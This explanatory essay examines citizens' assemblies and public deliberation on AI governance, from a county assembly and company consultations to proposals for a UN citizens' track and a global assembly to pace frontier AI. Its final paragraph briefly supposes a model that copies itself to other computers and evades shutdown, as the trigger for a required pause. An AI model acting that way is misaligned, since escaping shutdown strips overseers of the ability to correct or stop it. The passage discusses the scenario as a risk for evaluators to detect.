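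The commissioner clearly influenced the assembly. The question was about the county's own use of AI, and Jessica Rhodes, a member who worried about data centres, complained that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environment. She and a few others wrote environmental proposals in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to print them as an appendix. Members also heard from professors, AI company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway, but not from any county employee. The county executive kept staff away, which a spokesperson said was to protect the assembly's independence. As a result, members wrote rules for a tool that helps 911 operators without hearing from the people who run it. The assembly was connected to the council but not to the departments that would have to carry out its proposals.

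Members were due to present their report on 8 July. A few days later, Richmond (2026) reported the council's recognition of their work in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*. However, the council does not appear to have adopted any of the 35 recommendations by early December. A notice for New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, a November event with the two councilmembers who had sponsored the assembly, described what members approved but mentioned no new law. In *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*, Sanford (2026) reported that one of the two, Jared Mead, had said in June that he would "consider it a disappointment" if the council filed the proposals away.

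The council did act quickly on data centres, approving an emergency pause in June on their development for at least six months (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*). This is weak evidence that the assembly had any effect, because the approval came after the assembly's last vote but about two weeks before the presentation, and data centres were marginal to the assembly's question.

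### Companies ask about their products

AI companies began running their own public exercises in 2023. OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave, though the company said at the start that the experiments would not bind it. vTaiwan's *Recursive Public* describes one of the projects. In a worldwide discussion of what the priorities should be, at least 70% of participants agreed on 307 of 389 statements. Only 2 of 51 statements reached that level when a group of young people discussed how AI should vary between regions and cultures. A company that wants to announce a consensus can therefore make one much more likely by choosing the topic.

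The same year, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude, and trained an experimental model on the results. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used to train Claude 3. Meta brought together about 1,500 people in four countries to deliberate on how AI chatbots should treat their users.

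These exercises had some influence, which is easier to trace in the Anthropic example than in the People's Panel. Davies and his co-authors objected in their 2024 report that companies were asking the public for input to fine-tune their products but not letting it set goals or provide oversight. The people Anthropic consulted could say how Claude ought to treat a disabled user, but they had no say in whether the company should build a more powerful model and could not check afterwards that it had done what it promised.

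More recent exercises have been larger or more international, but with much the same limits. In 2025 OpenAI compared its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, with the views of over 1,000 people around the world. OpenAI decided which suggestions to accept, and it changed some passages and turned down other suggestions. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which had worked on Meta's forum, organised a cross-industry forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users. In October 2025 Davies and Colom described the plan as an online dialogue with thousands of people in the US and India, mixing small-group conversations with polling.

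The companies involved included Cohere and Meta. In statements published by Stanford FSI, which houses the lab, Cohere's Joelle Pineau looked forward to strengthening industry standards, and Meta's Rob Sherman said that technology serves people better when it is "grounded in their feedback and expectations". Neither promised to follow participants' recommendations. That December, the lab also helped hold a symposium on public attitudes to AI, where the fifty guests included two members of Congress, according to the Hoover Institution. This informal connection to legislators may prove more useful than the connection to the companies.

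No company appears to have bound itself in advance to the results of any of these exercises. The Democracy Levels framework in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) assesses how far an organisation uses democratic systems to make decisions, and separately how good those systems are. A forum with balanced briefings, skilled facilitators and a well-drawn sample can therefore do well on quality while deciding nothing. Competition is part of the reason companies have not bound themselves, since a company that let a panel delay its product could lose customers to a rival that did not. A cross-industry forum could in principle solve this, because a rule that every participating company accepted would put none of them at a disadvantage, but the companies would have to agree to be bound before they knew the result.

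Davies and Colom thought that industry could help fund citizens' input into the UN's meetings on AI, but they warned of "the risk of cooption". Cooption can happen even if a company doesn't rig anything. If it pays for ten well-run forums on how AI agents should behave, and nobody pays for one on whether to deploy them, officials will have plenty of evidence about the first question and may assume it is the one the public cares about.

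### Room for a fight

Deliberation encourages people to give reasons and look for common ground, and the legal scholars Cohen and Suzor argue that it can make a disputed decision look settled by hiding who was excluded or what was left off the agenda. Better funding would not solve this problem. Cohen and Suzor would keep deliberation, but they also want the public to be able to contest a company's decisions. They think this requires groups that can organise, power divided among people who can check one another, and information that doesn't come from the company.

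One of their examples is robodebt, the Australian government's automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. Campaigners, journalists, a whistleblower, lawyers bringing a class action, the ombudsman and several parliamentary committees helped expose its errors and illegality before a Royal Commission examined it. Many of these people were openly hostile to the scheme, and they did not need to reach a consensus with the officials running it. A four-day panel seems unlikely to have exposed these problems, especially if the responsible department had commissioned it.

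Outsider tactics answer part of this criticism. People who create their own assembly control its agenda, and a campaign can make the result harder for a company to ignore. Davies has moved further in this direction. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, a 2026 report he wrote with three co-authors, lists "community audit and hard civic power" among the ways to hold powerful organisations to account, along with the idea that these organisations need the public's permission to operate.

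Panel members chosen by lottery are strangers who disperse when the panel ends, so they are less able than a union or tenants' group to keep up pressure for years. If organisers use the panel's findings in a campaign, opponents have a reason to say that it was never neutral. Cohen and Suzor note that technology companies listen more to groups that represent major sources of revenue, so outside groups don't compete for influence on equal terms. A community also can't audit a system if the owner refuses access. It would need rights like those Connected by Data asked Parliament for in 2022, to see how a system affects people and to complain on their behalf.

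## Proposals for citizen deliberation in international AI policy

In spring 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an interviewer about his "dream scenario", in which everyone on Earth would discuss where to draw the limits on systems like GPT-4 and agree on the rules. He said he didn't think this was quite possible. Some people who had organised large deliberations thought a version of it was possible, and they arranged a call. They included Audrey Tang, who had run online consultations in Taiwan, and organisers of a global citizens' assembly on climate. Davies joined the call and wrote his "Nine considerations" the next day.

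Davies advised organisers to start from a decision. He also wanted an oversight group to scrutinise any global process, because AI firms had so much more money than governments and charities that they might capture the process. He wanted engineers and officials to watch citizens deliberate, since doing so can change their attitudes. He also sketched a way to combine methods. Local dialogues around the world would help people learn about AI and form opinions, and participants could then vote on statements online or enter a lottery for a global assembly.

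### Five designs

By September 2024 Davies and his co-authors had worked out five designs in *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*.

| Design | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative review | A panel follows a summit or scientific report and publishes its assessment | Members have a definite event or text to judge | It comes after most of the decisions |
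| Independent global assembly | A worldwide lottery picks 300 to 1,000 people, who hear evidence and make recommendations | It comes closest to a cross-section of humanity | It is expensive, and no world government exists to act on it |
| Distributed local dialogues | Local groups use shared materials and send their results to a central team | Many people can take part in their own language | The central team has to combine very uneven results |
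| Online collective intelligence | Thousands of people propose statements and vote, and software looks for agreement | It is quick and cheap per person | It misses people who are offline and allows little discussion |
| Commissioning body | A small organisation gets other assemblies, on health or climate for example, to consider a question about AI | Those assemblies already have members and money | AI gets little time, and the host controls the agenda |

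The People's Panel was the model for the deliberative review. For distributed dialogue, the most encouraging example is a 2025 project on generative AI in English schools, which the Department for Education commissioned and Connected by Data worked on. Teachers used a toolkit to run classroom discussions, and within six weeks the project had views from more than 1,000 students, who stressed their relationships with teachers. Davies (2026) says in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that this led to changes in the government's standards for AI in schools. He was describing his own organisation's work, but the claim is plausible because the department that commissioned the project also writes the standards. An international dialogue would rarely report to a body with that power.

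Online methods have spread furthest. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, gathers views on AI from people in over 70 countries. When thousands of people contribute, organisers are tempted to let a language model summarise the responses. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* considers using such models to turn public input into a constitution for AI, and warns that if a single model wrote a single draft, there would be no independent record to check the draft against. A participant whose comment had no effect could see that it had been received but could not find out why it had not changed the draft.

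### Choosing people from the whole world

Organisers of a global assembly can't draw names from a list of the world's eight billion people, because no such list exists. For the 2021 Global Assembly, which deliberated on climate around the time of COP26, a computer randomly picked 100 points on Earth, with densely populated areas more likely to be chosen. Local organisations near those points recruited possible members, and a second lottery chose 100 people who roughly matched the world's population on traits such as age, sex and education.

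This reaches people who would never see an online advertisement, but an assembly of 100 would leave out many countries. If places were drawn strictly in proportion to population, India and China would each get about 18 members on average. A country of 68 million, about the size of the UK, would average 0.85 members and have a 43% chance of getting none. With 300 members that chance falls to about 8%, which is a good argument for the larger assembly in the 2024 report. A country of five million would still probably have no members in an assembly of 1,000. Members don't represent their governments, so these gaps need not harm the discussion, but they give a government whose country is left out an easy reason to dismiss the result.

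The members then have to understand one another. In 2023 Davies thought machine translation alone was neither adequate nor legitimate enough to connect conversations between cultures. The technology has improved a great deal since, but members who can't check a translation have to trust it, and the best systems come from companies whose conduct the assembly might be judging. Human interpreters avoid that problem but add to the cost.

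Earlier global pilots cost about $1 million, or $10,000 a member for an assembly of 100. At that rate an assembly of 1,000 would cost $10 million, although some costs, such as preparing the evidence, would not grow with the number of members. The money comes mostly from richer countries, as do many of the organisers and experts, so people from those countries can end up choosing the question even when most members live elsewhere. Choosing members by lottery does not prevent this, so the 2024 designs need organisations in the global south to help set the agenda as well as find participants.

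### Two requests to the UN

In September 2025 the UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The arrangement resembles the one for climate, in which a scientific body assesses the evidence and countries meet every year. Davies and Colom quickly asked for the Scientific Panel to cover AI's social and environmental impacts and public attitudes to AI, and to include experts in these subjects. They also asked for a standing mechanism to bring citizens' voices into the Dialogue's meetings.

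The first request drew on an evidence review by Public Voices in AI, the research programme that the People's Panel members had later advised. The review examined over 320 pieces of international evidence on how people see AI. This evidence was of mixed quality and had gaps on how AI affects marginalised groups. More surveys like these would not fill the gaps, so Davies and Colom wanted the Scientific Panel to invite research, identify the robust findings and encourage work on what was missing. Davies was still asking for this in May 2026, shortly before the Panel presented its preliminary report.

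The Participatory AI Research & Practice Symposium (PAIRS) brings together people who study or organise public involvement in AI. It met in 2025 and again in 2026, alongside the summit in India. Davies sits on its programme committee and spoke for it at a UN consultation in March 2026 (Davies, 2026, *Informal Stakeholder Consultation on the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*). Research presented in India had shown the limits of consulting people only online. People who are affected by AI but don't use it can often be reached only through a community organisation they already know.

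### How a citizens' track would work

The second request became the citizens' track. On 6 July 2026, as the first Dialogue opened, Davies published a white paper on the track with Octavia Field Reid of the Ada Lovelace Institute, Susan Oman of the University of Sheffield and Rich Wilson of the Iswe Foundation, which promotes global citizens' assemblies.

The white paper and the May submission together suggest a yearly cycle. The Dialogue would identify questions that need wider public discussion, such as what schools should tell parents about AI tutors. Local groups would then discuss them at whatever level they could manage. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* sets out three levels: a brief local conversation, a community assembly that takes more time and planning, and a full citizens' assembly. Organisers would gather the results and present them at "docking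 points", where the Dialogue had already agreed to receive them. These might be a chance to influence the agenda before the meeting, or a slot in the main programme. Afterwards, someone would trace what happened to the public's suggestions and tell the participants.

A transnational assembly could work alongside the local ones. Davies also proposed live video links, so that people at a community assembly in Kampala, for example, could question experts in Geneva. These arrangements are cheaper than flying hundreds of people to a summit, and a local group benefits from the discussion even if the UN ignores it, since a school, for instance, could change its own rules on AI tutors.

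Combining the results would be harder. Suppose 300 community assemblies consider whether to ban AI tutors for young children, and a ban is supported by 140 of the 200 assemblies in rich countries and 30 of the 100 elsewhere. If organisers count every assembly equally, support is 57%. But rich countries have only about 15% of the world's population, and if organisers weight the results by population, support falls to 36%. Neither figure measures world opinion, since the groups chose to take part. The reasons people gave and a clear account of where they disagreed would be more useful to the UN than a percentage.

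Davies and his co-authors expect the track to improve alignment, agency and accountability. In AI research, "alignment" usually means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend. The white paper uses the term more broadly, to mean bringing both models and government policies closer to what diverse publics want and need. Agency means people understand AI critically, make local decisions about it and join the global debate. Accountability means they can put pressure on powerful organisations, including through community audits. Agency looks the most achievable, because a town can gain it without anyone's permission, while the other two depend on companies and governments changing what they do.

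The authors ask the leaders of international AI governance to commit to creating docking points. They ask funders to pay for local assemblies and for the less glamorous work of connecting them to global meetings. They also ask practitioners to share good evidence and materials, so that each group doesn't need to write its own introduction to AI. The request to leaders matters most, because assemblies with nowhere to send their results would repeat the People's Panel's difficulty on a much larger scale.

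### What 80 examples can prove

The campaign published the Public AI Voice and Engagement (PAVE) Case Book alongside the white paper to show that public participation in AI is practical. According to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN this week* (2026), the case book covers over 80 participatory and deliberative processes from the previous five years, with more than 200,000 participants from over 95 countries.

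Eighty citizens' assemblies of 100 people each would involve only 8,000 participants, so most of the 200,000 must have taken part in much larger exercises. Many of them may have voted or answered questions without deliberating.

Still, the case book is good evidence that people in very different places can be brought into discussions about AI, and it lets an organiser in one country copy a method used in another. It can't show how often participation works. Connected by Data's *Citizens' Track on AI Update* (2026) invited people to nominate projects they had commissioned, run or researched, and asked for "inspiring and good practice examples". People are less likely to nominate a project that failed. If 40 of the 80 projects had changed a policy, the success rate would look like one in two. But if another 320 projects had changed nothing and had not been nominated, the real rate would be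 one in ten.

The white paper's claim that inclusive models cut "through geopolitical and corporate gridlock" goes further than this evidence allows. To support it, researchers would need to list projects when the projects start, including those that later go badly, then check a year or two afterwards what each institution did and ask whether it would have done it anyway.

### After the first Global Dialogue

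The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas* (Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier, 2026) reports that over 2,000 people attended and that the main themes were opportunities, digital divides, safety and human rights. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (Chatham House, 2026) says the meeting led to a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues" to link existing governance initiatives and help countries strengthen their collective position.

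The Dialogue does not appear to have adopted a citizens' track. Davies had suggested in May that the track could be part of a "Dialogue of Dialogues", so the proposal gives him a chance to argue for it, but governments could link their own initiatives and leave citizens' assemblies out. Campaigners will also have to persuade the new co-chairs who are taking over.

The campaign had two official side events in Geneva and a booth at AI for Good, a large UN technology fair held the same week. Connected by Data's *Reflections from an Expo Booth* (2026), by Emily Macaulay, reports that most visitors to the booth were selling AI products, looking for jobs or working for charities, and few had any power in the UN process. The name "Citizens' Track" confused people, and some thought the booth was offering governments an AI tool for tracking people's citizenship status. Macaulay still considered it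 a success to have reached people who would never have looked for a side event on participation.

Funding is a more serious problem. The University of Sheffield, the Swiss foreign ministry, PAIRS and the funder AI Collaborative had provided seed money, but at the end of July Davies wrote on Connected by Data's blog that the next steps had no dedicated budget. He was planning a small "delivery unit" and hoped that hundreds of community assemblies would feed into the next Dialogue. The assemblies would need a common toolkit, and in September Davies and his partners scheduled workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to help design it.

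The next Dialogue is due in New York in 2027, and Switzerland will host that year's AI summit in Geneva. The Swiss government has already put some money into the idea, so the summit may be the easier place to get a first docking point. Even 20 assemblies with a promise that their results will be heard and answered in writing would be a better test than hundreds whose results no one has promised to read.

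### An assembly to set the pace of AI

Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang have made a much more ambitious proposal. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), they call for a citizens' assembly that would reflect humanity's diversity, be independent of AI companies and national governments, and help slow the development of the most capable systems. They wrote it days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace and Altman agreed.

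They argue that companies and countries race because they don't trust one another to stop. They compare this to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Everyone prefers the stag, and a hunter goes after a hare only if he doubts the others.

An example with invented numbers shows how much trust a shared slowdown takes. Suppose slowing down is worth 4 to each company if they all do it and 0 if any other company races, while racing is worth 3 whatever the others do. A company should then slow down only if it thinks there is more than a 75% chance that all its rivals will. If it has five rivals and is 90% sure of each, independently, the chance that all five slow down is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so it races. If it is 95% sure of each, the chance is about 77%, so it slows down.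 A small increase in trust can therefore change what every company does.

Landemore and Tang think this requires verification and a witness that all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, which helps with verification. But a rival has little reason to trust evaluators whom the companies engage and who judge risks against the companies' own limits. An independent assembly might be more believable, especially if it chose the limits and left technical experts to check whether companies stay within them.

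The argument fails if the race is not a stag hunt. If the payoff for racing while everyone else slows down were 5 instead, each company would do better by racing even when it was certain the others would slow down. More trust would then be useless, and only penalties or a binding agreement would help. President Trump seemed to see the race this way in September 2026, when he said that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Landemore and Tang would answer that a lead is worth little if it ends in disaster. They may well be right, but the assembly would have to convince governments of that before it could reassure each of them that the others would slow down.

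### Authority, representativeness and speed

Neither proposal has any power to enforce its results. Before the 2025 Paris summit, DemocracyNext argued that a global citizens' assembly has "no public authority with teeth" to report to, and proposed local and regional assemblies instead. The citizens' track needs less authority, because it is meant only to give citizens a hearing. But the Dialogue it is meant to influence is weak. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* points out that member states could decide the UN's AI institutions are ineffective and end their mandate.

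Landemore and Tang are asking for far more, because they need Washington and Beijing to change course. In a 2023 Fortune article with Andrew Sorota, they had wanted the UN to commission global deliberations on AI because they saw it as the most likely source of legitimacy. The assembly they now propose would be independent of national governments, which should make it more credible to rivals but also means that no government has to listen to it. The practical tools for a slowdown are also missing. Pacing the Frontier (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

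A global lottery would be more representative than hundreds of self-selected local groups, though the groups would involve many more people. A fair lottery might also produce an answer that Landemore and Tang don't want, because if the assembly is to set the pace of AI, it has to be free to choose a faster one. In five American polls that Hendrix collected, between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. But most members of a global assembly would come from poorer countries, and some might care more about getting access to AI than about slowing it.

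The two also differ in what remains when the meeting ends. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises researchers' focus on sortition and deliberation, and favours studying the enduring publics that shape how people act together. Community assemblies run by existing local groups fit that view better. Their members already know each other and can keep pressing a council or an employer, which a hundred strangers on a video call mostly can't do.

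The citizens' track is slow by design. A question that emerges from one Dialogue would be answered at the next, about a year later, by which time companies may have released several new models. That delay is tolerable for rules about schools or hiring, where the underlying disagreements last for years, but far too long for deciding whether a company should halt a particular training run. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of oversight by panels chosen by lottery, claims that panels can reconvene quickly enough to keep up with technology. Reconvening a panel is quicker than recruiting a new one, but members would still need time to understand new evidence, which would have to be translated into dozens of languages.

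*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests a better approach, in which an assembly could set the bounds for emergency action in advance. Members might decide, for example, that a company must pause if outside evaluators find that its model can copy itself to other computers and evade shutdown. The evaluators could then apply the rule in days. But governments or companies would have to accept the rule beforehand, and the assembly would need to meet again whenever changes in the technology made it outdated.
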